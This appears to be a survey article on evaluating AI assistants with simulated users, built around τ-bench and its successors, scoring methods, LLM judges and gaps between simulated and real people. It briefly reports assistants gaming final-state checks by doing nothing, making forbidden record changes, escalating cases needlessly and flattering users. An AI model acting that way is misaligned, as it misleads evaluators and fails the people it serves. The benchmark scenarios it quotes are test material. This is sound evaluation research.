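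The assistant's error rate is hard to set. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, 400 answers will contain only about 20 mistakes, too few for a precise estimate of how often users accept them. Making it wrong half the time would produce 200 mistakes, but users who get feedback would soon stop trusting it. A compromise is to give each person a mostly accurate assistant and plant one or two mistakes in its answers. The evaluator can then measure how often users accept right and wrong answers, and combine those rates with the assistant's error rate in ordinary use.

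If a wrong answer is worse than no answer in the real decision, as it often is with medicines or investments, users should be paid less for a wrong answer than for no answer. Otherwise, guessing may be a sensible response to the rules of the test. If people would normally search the web or ask a second chatbot, both the group with the assistant and the comparison group should be free to do so, and the evaluator should record what they look up.

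## How do simulated users work, and how are their conversations scored?

Simulated users are cheap to run. In *τ²-bench*, a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and running all 279 conversations costs about $40.

### Writing a simulated user

The language model follows written instructions to act as a particular person. In τ²-bench, some instructions are the same for every conversation, and the rest describe a scenario for one task. In one scenario, the model plays Sophia Silva, who wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on May 26.

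Her goal in the scenario is to book the same flight she had on May 10 and bring a second passenger. The scenario lists what she knows, such as her customer ID, and what she doesn't, such as the flight number, which the assistant has to look up. It also settles her choices in advance. If the price is over $500, she drops the second passenger and books only for herself. She will pay only with a travel certificate.

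The general instructions tell her to give a detail only when the assistant asks for it, to use her own words, and to treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown. Without such rules, the model playing her could reveal everything in its first message or invent a booking reference.

Some scenarios add a persona, a short description of the user's background and manner. One persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and worries that restarting the phone will delete precious photos.

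The conversation ends when the model outputs one of three markers. They mean that the user has what she wanted, that the assistant has transferred her to somebody else, or that the scenario doesn't cover the situation.

| Information | Assistant | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Yes | No |
| Customer records | Yes, through tools | Only what the scenario mentions |
| The user's goal, limits and persona | Only what the user reveals | Yes |
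| The correct final result | No | No |

Real customers are more flexible than Sophia. Someone with a $500 limit may well pay $510, or use a credit card if the certificate doesn't work. The scenario rules this out because the scoring needs a single correct booking.

Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. When reviewers checked GPT-4.1 as a simulated user, they found mistakes in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. The mistakes made it impossible for the assistant to succeed in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones.

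### Comparing the final database with the correct one

The original τ-bench, from 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The assistant works for the company and has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Under the retail policy, for example, it can cancel an order only if the order is pending and the customer has explicitly agreed.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the one the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks also require the assistant to tell the customer certain facts. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the program checks for these by searching the assistant's messages for the expected text. The assistant must pass both checks to get any credit.

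Sometimes the correct result is no change. In one retail scenario, a customer wants to remove an air purifier from his order. If he can't, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. The policy doesn't allow the first request, and it requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment method. Unless he paid with a gift card, the assistant should leave the order unchanged.

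### Succeeding every time

An assistant may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, partly because the simulated user words things differently. τ-bench therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an assistant succeeds in 90% of runs on every task, then:

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight runs. A similarly named measure, pass@k, requires just one success in k runs and would be almost 100% here.

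An assistant that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. A company could send that tenth kind of request to a human, but it can't do this with random failures.

Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, four runs form six pairs. If three runs succeed, three of the pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

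*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to this kind of measurement because the database check removes subjective judgement. But the simulated user's mistakes also add up over repeated runs. If they make success impossible in a random 13% of conversations, even a perfect assistant has a pass^8 of only 0.87⁸, or 33%.

### A customer who has to do the repair

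In τ-bench, the assistant acts on the customer's behalf. τ²-bench, which the customer-service AI company Sierra released in June 2025, comes closer to testing advice because it adds phone-company tasks in which the user often has to carry out the repair.

In one task, the customer's phone shows "No Service" because it is in flight mode and the SIM card has come loose. The assistant can see the customer's account but not the phone. The simulated user has 30 tools for checking the phone and changing its settings, but can use them only when the assistant asks.

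In a sample conversation, the assistant asks about the phone's connection and then has the user turn off flight mode. The phone still has no signal, so the assistant asks about the SIM card and tells the user to take it out and put it back in. A program then checks whether the phone has service. An assistant that knew the solution but explained it badly would score zero.

The researchers built these tasks by combining 15 groups of simple faults. This gave 2,285 possible tasks, of which they used 114. A program confirmed that the listed repairs solve each task and that the problem remains until the user has completed all of them. This check guards against wrong answer keys.

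GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks when it could operate the phone itself, compared with 34% when it had to guide a user. For o4-mini, another older model, the gap was 25 points. The test therefore measures the payoff both for the assistant alone and for a user with the assistant. The baseline for a user without the assistant is close to zero by design because the simulated user does nothing until asked, whereas many real customers would have checked flight mode before they called.

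The tools also make the instructions easier to follow than they would be in real life. When the assistant says to reinsert the SIM card, the simulated user has a tool that does it, and never has to find the tray or something to open it with. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice.

Assistants tended to do better with an office administrator comfortable with phones than with the retired librarian. Oddly, users with no persona were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder. But each task had only one randomly assigned persona, so differences between tasks may explain part of these results.

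The next version, *τ³-bench*, came out on March 18, 2026 and made three changes:

- **A bank with scattered rules.** The assistant has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe this part, which still scores changes to the records. GPT-5.2, the best model at release, completed about 25% of the tasks, and the best model tested still completed only 40% when it received exactly the right documents. Barres, one of the researchers behind the test, reported that the top score without this help had reached 37.4% by May.
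- **Spoken conversations.** Simulated callers have accents, interrupt, and phone from noisy places. Voice assistants completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. One misheard letter in a confirmation code can be enough to make a call fail.
- **Corrected tasks.** Sierra's announcement says the corrections cover the airline, retail and phone tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 in airline and retail but describes the phone tasks as unchanged. Airline and retail scores from before and after the corrections aren't comparable.

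### A traveller who only hints

Sophia knows what she wants and says so when asked. The simulated travellers in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are less direct. A traveller first gives only the basic facts of the trip and what she needs, such as a flight and a hotel. She then hints at her preferences one at a time, either when the assistant asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. If she wants a direct flight, she may say that her schedule is packed and she likes to keep travel time short.

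The assistant searches a prepared list of options and recommends one for each part of the trip. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, any other suitable option scores 0.8, and everything else scores 0. If the assistant recommends the cheapest suitable hotel, a suitable but more expensive flight and an unsuitable restaurant, its score is (1 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.6.

GPT-4o had the highest score of eleven models from that time, at 0.33. In another version of the test, the assistant could recommend several options for each part, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although its conversations brought out 15% of the travellers' preferences. Claude 4 Sonnet's conversations brought out 42%, but it scored 0.61. This version rewards guessing widely, since a long enough list will include a good option, but a real traveller would still have to pick that option out.

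### The same task with different users

In *PersonaChatBench* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues gave each task to several different simulated users. The test has 806 tasks in six domains, and they ran it on 20 models.

Each simulated user has a private card that describes a persona and its needs, such as a preference for hints over full solutions. The assistant never sees the card, and the user never sees the hidden tests or reference answers. In five of the domains, every conversation about a task starts with the same question and the same first reply from the assistant, but in maths the opening message depends on the persona. For comparison, a neutral user has the same facts but no card.

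Deng and colleagues score the task separately from how well the assistant met the user's needs. A language model gives the assistant 1, 0.5 or 0 for each need, but only if the user expressed it and the assistant had a chance to respond.

The table gives the task scores out of 100. The last column is the difference in score between the easiest and hardest kinds of user, averaged over all 20 models.

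| Domain | What the task score measures | Lowest to highest model | Gap between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Whether the assistant covered the questions it should ask | 40–62 | 7.0 |
| Coding | Hidden tests | 62–97 | 8.1 |
| Maths | Correct final solution and reasoning | 81–99 | 1.6 |
| Finance | Experts' rubric | 35–65 | 3.1 |
| Customer service | Outcome of the case and actions taken | 23–94 | 9.0 |

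Individual models sometimes varied much more. On the same 132 customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 95% of the time with self-doubting users but only 72% of the time with users who asked for reasons. Requests for reasons sometimes led assistants to pass the case to a manager unnecessarily. Deng and colleagues chose such cases for their large gaps and warn that they aren't typical.

In health, all 20 assistants scored higher with an informed, talkative patient than with a private one in a hurry. The talkative patient volunteers test results that the other never mentions, so part of the gap comes from how much information the user provides.

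The finance scores depend on when the simulated user ends the conversation. Neutral users left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for users with a persona. Some rubric items earn credit if the assistant mentions them in any reply, so a longer conversation gives it more chances to score. The assistant scored slightly higher with persona users, but most of the difference came from these items, so the higher score doesn't mean its final advice was better.

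The assistant often completed the task without meeting all of the user's needs. In 44% of the coding conversations where the program passed its tests, the assistant missed or only partly met at least one need. In customer service, self-doubting customers had the highest average task score, 79, but the lowest score for needs, 37. They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their records, but it could resolve the case without doing so.

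OpenAI's models took the first four places for meeting users' needs. GPT-6 Luna, the OpenAI model that came fourth, did most of the grading. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own answers, so repeating the grading with a judge from another company would be worthwhile.

GPT-6 Luna also checked most of the simulated users. In the five domains with a pass-or-fail check, about 96% of the conversations passed. This check covers whether a simulated user stuck to its card and facts, not whether real people behave that way.

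The travel tasks come from UserBench and keep its scoring, which requires a recorded choice. When one user wanted to put off deciding, GPT-6 Luna let her, and it got full marks for meeting her needs but zero for the task. Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car although the user had asked to keep it provisional, and it got zero for meeting the user's needs but full marks for the task. Kimi K3 did the same task but asked for confirmation first, and got full marks on both.

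An unsuitable choice also scores zero under this rule, so an assistant can't lower its score by pushing the user to decide. The laptop shop's rule avoids this problem by giving −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. Deng and colleagues leave travel out of their average task score for a similar reason.

### How each kind of scoring fails

These tests use three kinds of scoring. A program can compare the final state of a database or phone with the correct state, or run hidden tests on something the assistant produced, such as code. A language model can also judge the conversation against a rubric.

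**Final-state scoring can reward an assistant for doing nothing.** *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an assistant that ends the conversation immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because the correct result is often an unchanged database. GPT-4o scored about 35% on those tasks when τ-bench came out. The do-nothing assistant's pass^8 is also 38%, because it gets the same result on every attempt.

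The answer key may also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who cancels two flights and asks what the others cost. The assistant correctly answered $708, but the program was searching for "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. Experts disagreed with the official result on 11 of the 112 τ²-bench tasks in this audit. In eight of these, the program had marked a success as a failure.

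*τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because the rest had problems such as wrong answer keys or unclear instructions. Checking tasks by hand before release helps catch such problems. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which has emotional simulated customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks and found 101 that needed correcting.

A correct final state also doesn't prove that the assistant followed the rules. An assistant that cancels the right order without asking the customer to confirm leaves the same database as one that asks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, has a judge record whether the assistant followed the policy, but doesn't count this toward the score.

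**Hidden tests cover only the product.** In one PersonaChatBench conversation, Fable 5.1 wrote a program that passed the tests and a worked example that gave the right number, but it explained one of the steps incorrectly. The user had asked for a walkthrough because she wanted to understand that calculation. In another conversation, the user asked for tidier code, and the rewrite left out something the program needed.

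**A language-model judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong.** In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and had GPT-4.1 mini judge each one twice. The judge's two verdicts matched each other 98% of the time, but they matched the official result only 56% of the time. Of the 1,007 conversations that failed the official check, the judge passed 929.

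Im and a colleague also labelled 120 conversations without seeing the scores. The table shows how often each method matched their labels, with the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| Method | Was the task done correctly? | Did the assistant follow the policy? | Was it right to change, or not change, the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
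| Judge with the policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Always answering "yes" | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The judge did little better than a rule that approves everything. No method beat that rule at deciding whether the policy was followed, but the two people also found this difficult, agreeing on only 65% of conversations at first and 74% after discussing the criteria.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the assistant made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have kept. The judge passed all 11, even with the policy in front of it. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the records should have changed with whether they did. This was guaranteed because Im counted only unexpected changes among the 11.

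Judges become less consistent when they also write the rubric. LiveMCPBench uses such a judge, and when Vaghasiya and colleagues ran it 23 times with the same assistant, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that variation came from the assistant, which also behaved differently from run to run.

Combining the methods can reduce these errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a test in which a program first checks the facts. A judge then assesses only matters such as tone and clarity, and can't overrule a failed check. The results agreed with experts 95.5% of the time, and in all 19 disagreements the test was too strict. But the team chose the tasks itself, so other tests might not agree with experts as often.

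*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of scoring to develop a customer-service assistant for a food-delivery company. A program checked whether refunds and cancellations had really happened in simulated cases, and a separate inspection looked for other failures in the same conversations. Over five rounds of training, the assistant's success rate in the simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, while its failure rate in the inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace, did better in the simulated cases but had a failure rate of 4.60% in the inspection.

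## How far do results with simulated users differ from results with real people?

A simulated customer can stick to its script and still be much easier to help than a real one. Researchers measure the difference by giving the same tasks to people and to language models playing people. They check whether the simulated users talk like people, whether an assistant succeeds equally often with both groups, and whether several assistants rank in the same order with both.

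### Three kinds of agreement

A simulated user can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Suppose two assistants have these success rates (the numbers are invented).

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| First simulated user | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Second simulated user | 52% | 58% | 55% |

With the first simulated user, both assistants score 20 points too high, but A is still ahead. With the second, the average score is correct, but the wrong assistant is ahead. The table doesn't measure how natural the conversations sound. A simulated user could write like a hurried customer, typos included, and still approve work that a real customer would send back.

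Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether four published methods for checking simulated users could detect planted faults. They started from recordings of real people working with an AI on things like web apps and games, and had a language model play each person. Then they added one of ten faults, such as a changed goal or a bias towards one assistant. No method detected more than six of the faults, and all four missed the bias, although it changed the assistants' ranks. Some combined scores went up when the simulated user was told to approve broken work.

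The team's method caught all ten faults, but the team had chosen those faults itself. The team also compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and none was best on every level. The simulated user from *SimulatorArena* came closest to the reference ranking of assistants, while the team's own came closest to how people had behaved.

### How simulated customers talk

Two studies ran τ-bench, the customer-service test that checks the company's records at the end, with people in place of the simulated customer. For *Lost in Simulation*, researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in eight groups of about 40 people and a ninth of 22. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant.

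*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models playing the customer. The participants covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task, and the assistant was GPT-5.2.

The table shows how often certain things appeared in the customer's messages when GPT-4o played the customer.

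| Share of messages | Study | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a question | *Lost in Simulation* | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| With a polite phrase | *Lost in Simulation* | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| With a polite phrase | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Three words or fewer | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Expressing doubt | Zhou and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.6% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name, ZIP code and, if available, the order number, a participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o. In another task, the assistant found the wrong booking. The participant typed "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested trying a different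 one.

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, then had language models write the user's next message. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulated user pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulated user and two Claude-based ones came close to the real pattern, so results from one simulated user are weak evidence about another.

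### How often the assistant succeeds

An assistant's score can change even if the assistant stays the same. *Lost in Simulation* ran GPT-4o on all 115 retail tasks with four different models playing the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Success rate of the same assistant |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

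The gap of nearly nine points may be partly due to Sonnet 4.5 having seen the tasks in training.

On the 18 tasks that people also did, GPT-4o succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. The rate was 50.6% among participants who mainly spoke Standard American English, but its closeness to the simulated rate is misleading because the simulation's errors on different tasks cancelled out.

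The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of five runs succeeded with a simulated customer. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where three of the five runs had succeeded, it succeeded with only 39.0%. So the simulation overstated the difficulty of the hardest tasks and understated that of moderately difficult ones. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points per level, but by less than one point overall.

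Luck probably explains some of this gap. An assistant with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some "impossible" tasks were therefore only difficult, and a second set of runs with the same simulated customer would also have produced some successes. Each level contains only three tasks, so one odd task can change the result a lot.

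Zhou and colleagues found a more consistent error. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% at most, which is 14 points too high. With four models trained specifically to imitate users or people, the rate was lower than with real people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following a complicated script, not to greater realism.

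### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4o played the customer in both *Lost in Simulation* and the study by Zhou and colleagues. The average gap per difficulty level between success rates with GPT-4o and with real people was 15.1 points for US participants in the first study, but only 9.6 points in the second. Separate groups of people in the second study differed from each other by 8.1 points, so the gap between GPT-4o and people there was not much larger than the gap between groups of people.

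Much of this difference could come from how each team sorted the tasks. Zhou and colleagues defined a task's difficulty by the assistant's average success across all the simulated customers, so a few unlucky runs mattered less. They also had nine times as many tasks.

The choice of tasks could also explain why one study found errors in both directions and the other found mostly inflation. The 18-task sample had equal numbers of tasks from every difficulty level, which made it harder than the full retail set (50% success compared with 67.8%). If simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and many others too easy, a sample with more hard tasks will show less inflation overall. The studies also tested different assistants, and GPT-5.2 may benefit more than GPT-4o from a cooperative customer.

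Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the participants' conversations and kept only those with acceptable role-playing and survey answers. *Lost in Simulation* mentions no such filter. Removing careless participants would tend to raise the human success rate, so the filter can't explain why Zhou and colleagues found more inflation, and the gap might have been larger without it.

### People whom the simulation fits worst

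A single simulated customer can't reveal that an assistant serves some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o succeeded with 39.4% of participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English, 11 percentage points lower than its rate with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, where the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, though one of those two groups had only 22 people.

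The simulated results also fit these participants worse, with an average gap per level of 20.3 points. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenya, 17.6 for Nigeria, and 18.9 for both India and African American Vernacular English. Success rates didn't differ significantly between countries.

The study recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

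### Combining the checks in one index

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulated customer in a score from 0 to 100, the average of six components. Four of them cover behaviour. For each habit, such as politeness, the team takes the rate among people, H, and the rate for the model, M:

Similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of H and M) / (H + M)

People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (15.3 + 49.0) = 48. The fifth component is 100 minus the average gap in success rates across difficulty levels. For the sixth, the models filled in the same survey about the conversation as the participants.

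| Component | People against other people | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Questions, doubt and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Frustration, blame and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

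DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as people matched each other, although its writing was among the least humanlike. An evaluator who needs a realistic success rate but looks only at the index could reject a suitable model.

The formula also penalizes a model heavily for missing a rare habit. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a model never does, it scores 0 for that habit, well below GPT-4o's 48 for excessive politeness. The behaviour scores compare averages, so they can miss a simulated user that pursues the wrong goal in an ordinary tone. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues adapted this study's measures for their test with planted faults, the measures detected none of the ten.

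Simulated ratings can be more generous than those of real people. In the survey, GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants. It scored the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-option scale and willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale, but it scored task success slightly lower.

Participants also often disagreed with the official scoring. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A participant who can't see the company's records may be wrong about what the assistant did.

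### Which assistant comes out ahead

Simulated users seem to work better when the goal is to compare assistants. For *SimulatorArena*, 107 people had 909 conversations with nine assistants about maths problems or documents they wanted to write, and rated the assistants out of 10. GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation with the same assistant and rated it too.

The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They then compared the human and simulated averages with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With basic instructions, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 with details about the person. The simulations with these details cost less than 3% as much as using people.

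The correlation depends on what the researchers average.

| Ratings compared | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The last row is the relevant one for choosing an assistant, and its results are strong for tutoring and weak for documents. The weak result may not reflect a flaw in the simulation, because people rated seven of the nine writing assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven could easily be due to chance. Single conversations are also hard to predict because ratings vary so much between people. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time.

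Different details helped in each task. For tutoring, the best description covered how the person interacts, including how long their messages are and how often they ask for clarification. Describing spelling and grammar hardly helped. For documents, the full description worked better than the partial ones, but giving GPT-4o a target message length instead of a description worked equally well (0.71).

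Simulated users that sounded more human again did not necessarily produce more accurate rankings of assistants. In tutoring, the simulated students hardest to tell from people had instructions on writing style and message length, but their results had a correlation of only 0.63 with those from real students. The simulated students with the highest correlation were easier to identify as simulated.

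The correlations may be somewhat too high because GPT-4o wrote each description from the person's real conversation. If a bad tutor frustrated a student, GPT-4o could describe frustration as part of the student's character, and the simulated student would then be frustrated with the same tutor. This is one of the ten faults that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues list.

These correlations also concern ratings, while the payoff in tutoring is whether the student solves the problem. In a comparison of simulated and real students' final answers, the best method scored 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing would score just under 0.5.

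*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared model rankings from a larger group, 530 people in 52 countries, with rankings from a parallel simulation in which GPT-4o played each participant. The people talked to four models without knowing which was which. The simulation recovered the overall order of the models, but it predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own repeated judgements did. Both the real and the simulated participants preferred models trained on people's preferences. That training had also made the models more flattering, so a simulation can reproduce a popularity ranking without showing which model leaves users better off.

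### From the next click to the final purchase

Records of real shopping let researchers compare simulated users with people who aren't playing a role. In *USERARENA*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform. They tested simulated shoppers in two ways. In a *replay*, the simulated shopper sees the real shopper's screen at each step and predicts the next action. In a *rollout*, it shops on its own, so one odd click can change the rest of the session.

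| Simulated shopper | Correct next action | Error in average session length | Difference in how sessions end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 2.9 actions | 0.28 |
| SimUSER | 17% | 9.3 actions | 0.07 |
| STA | 29% | 1.8 actions | 0.15 |
| OPTD | 32% | 1.7 actions | 0.04 |

The last column compares the shares of sessions that end in a purchase, with something only in the cart, with nothing chosen, or at the step limit. The value is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

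Customer-R1 correctly predicted the next action almost twice as often as SimUSER, but its sessions ended much less like real ones. SimUSER's sessions ended nearly as real ones did but were the wrong length. OPTD, which Zhao and colleagues developed, did best on next actions, endings and session length. It still missed two-thirds of the next actions (counting each kind of action equally and leaving out scrolling). A perfect score isn't realistic, because a shopper could often have reasonably clicked on something else.

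The platform had also tested two ways of ranking products on real shoppers. Zhao and colleagues repeated this comparison with 10,000 simulated users and measured the change in how often people clicked on the products they saw. If the real change is set to 1, the simulated changes were:

| Simulated shopper | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, with no extra training | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.02 |
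| Shop-R1 | 0.16 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.19 |
| STA | 0.30 |
| OPTD | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.15 |

All eight simulated shoppers favoured the same product ranking as the real shoppers, but the size of the effect ranged from almost zero to twice that seen in real shoppers. The two GPT-6 models, by far the most capable in the table, both overestimated it. The test compared only two options, so a simulated shopper had an even chance of picking the right one by luck. More clicks also don't mean that shoppers bought better products.

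### What the gaps do to a measured benefit

An error in either the payoff with the assistant or the unaided baseline changes the measured benefit of advice. Suppose people succeed 40% of the time alone and 64% with an assistant, a benefit of 24 points, while simulated users succeed 78% of the time with the assistant. If simulated users also succeed 40% of the time alone, the measured benefit is 38 points, which is too high. If they know more than people do and succeed 60% of the time alone, the measured benefit is 18 points, which is too low. An evaluator who never tests the simulated users alone can't tell which case applies.

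Comparing two assistants requires no baseline, and any error that affects both equally cancels out. But a cooperative simulated user doesn't help all assistants equally. In a hypothetical example, one assistant acts on whatever it hears and another first asks for missing facts. Both might succeed 78% of the time with simulated users who volunteer everything, while with real people the first might succeed 58% of the time and the second 70%.

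Simulated failures can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. *Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. It attributes 48.9% of the simulated failures to the assistant alone and 40% to the user alone, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% of the failures with real people. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would underestimate how often people misunderstand, leave something out or follow only part of the advice.

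The difference may matter more when the advice is bad. Huang found that after a challenge, one GPT-based simulated user disputed the assistant 21% of the time when the assistant was right and 49% when it was wrong. Real users disputed it 19% and 24% of the time, so they were much worse at noticing errors.

As a rough illustration, we can count every dispute as rejecting the advice and every other reply as accepting it. If the assistant is right in only 30% of disagreements, simulated users lose 0.7 × 0.51 − 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.12 correct answers per disagreement, while real users lose 0.7 × 0.76 − 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.29. The simulation would understate the harm by more than half. In the medical study with scripted illnesses, simulated patients also made the assistant look safer, because they chose the right level of care more often than people did.

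### Paid participants are stand-ins too

The people in both τ-bench studies were also playing assigned roles, not getting help with their own orders. In one *Lost in Simulation* task, the participant plays a lottery winner who wants the most expensive version of every item in an order, with the shoes in the same size. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a real need.

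Participants could do worse than real customers because they have to find the facts in a script, while a customer usually knows what she ordered. Some of the failures that the researchers blamed on users may have come from misreading the script. But participants could also do better, because the script says what to accept if their first choice isn't available. A real customer may not have thought about that, and she may give up halfway through.

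We therefore don't know how far the simulated results are from real use. The highest simulated success rate was 77.8%, and paid participants reached 63.6%. The simulated rate would be about 8 points too high if real customers succeeded 70% of the time, and about 28 points too high if they succeeded 50% of the time.

*SimulatorArena* reduced this problem by letting people choose their own maths problem or writing topic, though it still paid them to take part. Records of ordinary use, like those of Zhao and colleagues and Huang, need no script. They are useful for checking a simulated user's habits, but they contain only people's replies to the assistant they used, so they can't show how the same people would fare with a new one.

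## What makes a simulated user more like a real one?

Most attempts to improve simulated users start from records of real conversations. Some researchers describe people's habits in the simulator's instructions, while others train a model on people's messages. These simulated users usually sound more human, but an assistant's success rate with them isn't always closer to its success rate with real people.

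### Copying habits from real conversations

A language model playing a customer tends to write like a polite assistant, because its developers trained it to be one. Instructions about the customer's mood can make it overact instead. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked at how different models handle the mood instructions in τ-bench, such as "You are extremely distraught". GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset, while Llama 3 70B added stage directions such as sobbing and choking back tears. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. The word "distraught" doesn't specify how upset the customer should sound, so the difficulty of the test depends on which model plays the customer.

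RealUserSim replaces these instructions with 7,275 profiles of real people, drawn from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands, most with examples from the person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with examples such as "hmm i think the older people". The examples show the model playing the user how strong the habit should be.

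In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o played the user in new versions of 600 real conversations, with and without a profile. It also judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five traits. The match rate was 24.2% without a profile and 45.3% with a profile. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, but the average for the other four traits, which concern style and behaviour, rose from 7% to 33%. These figures may be somewhat too high because, although the team removed examples that came from the test conversation, the commands still came from that conversation for people with only one on record.

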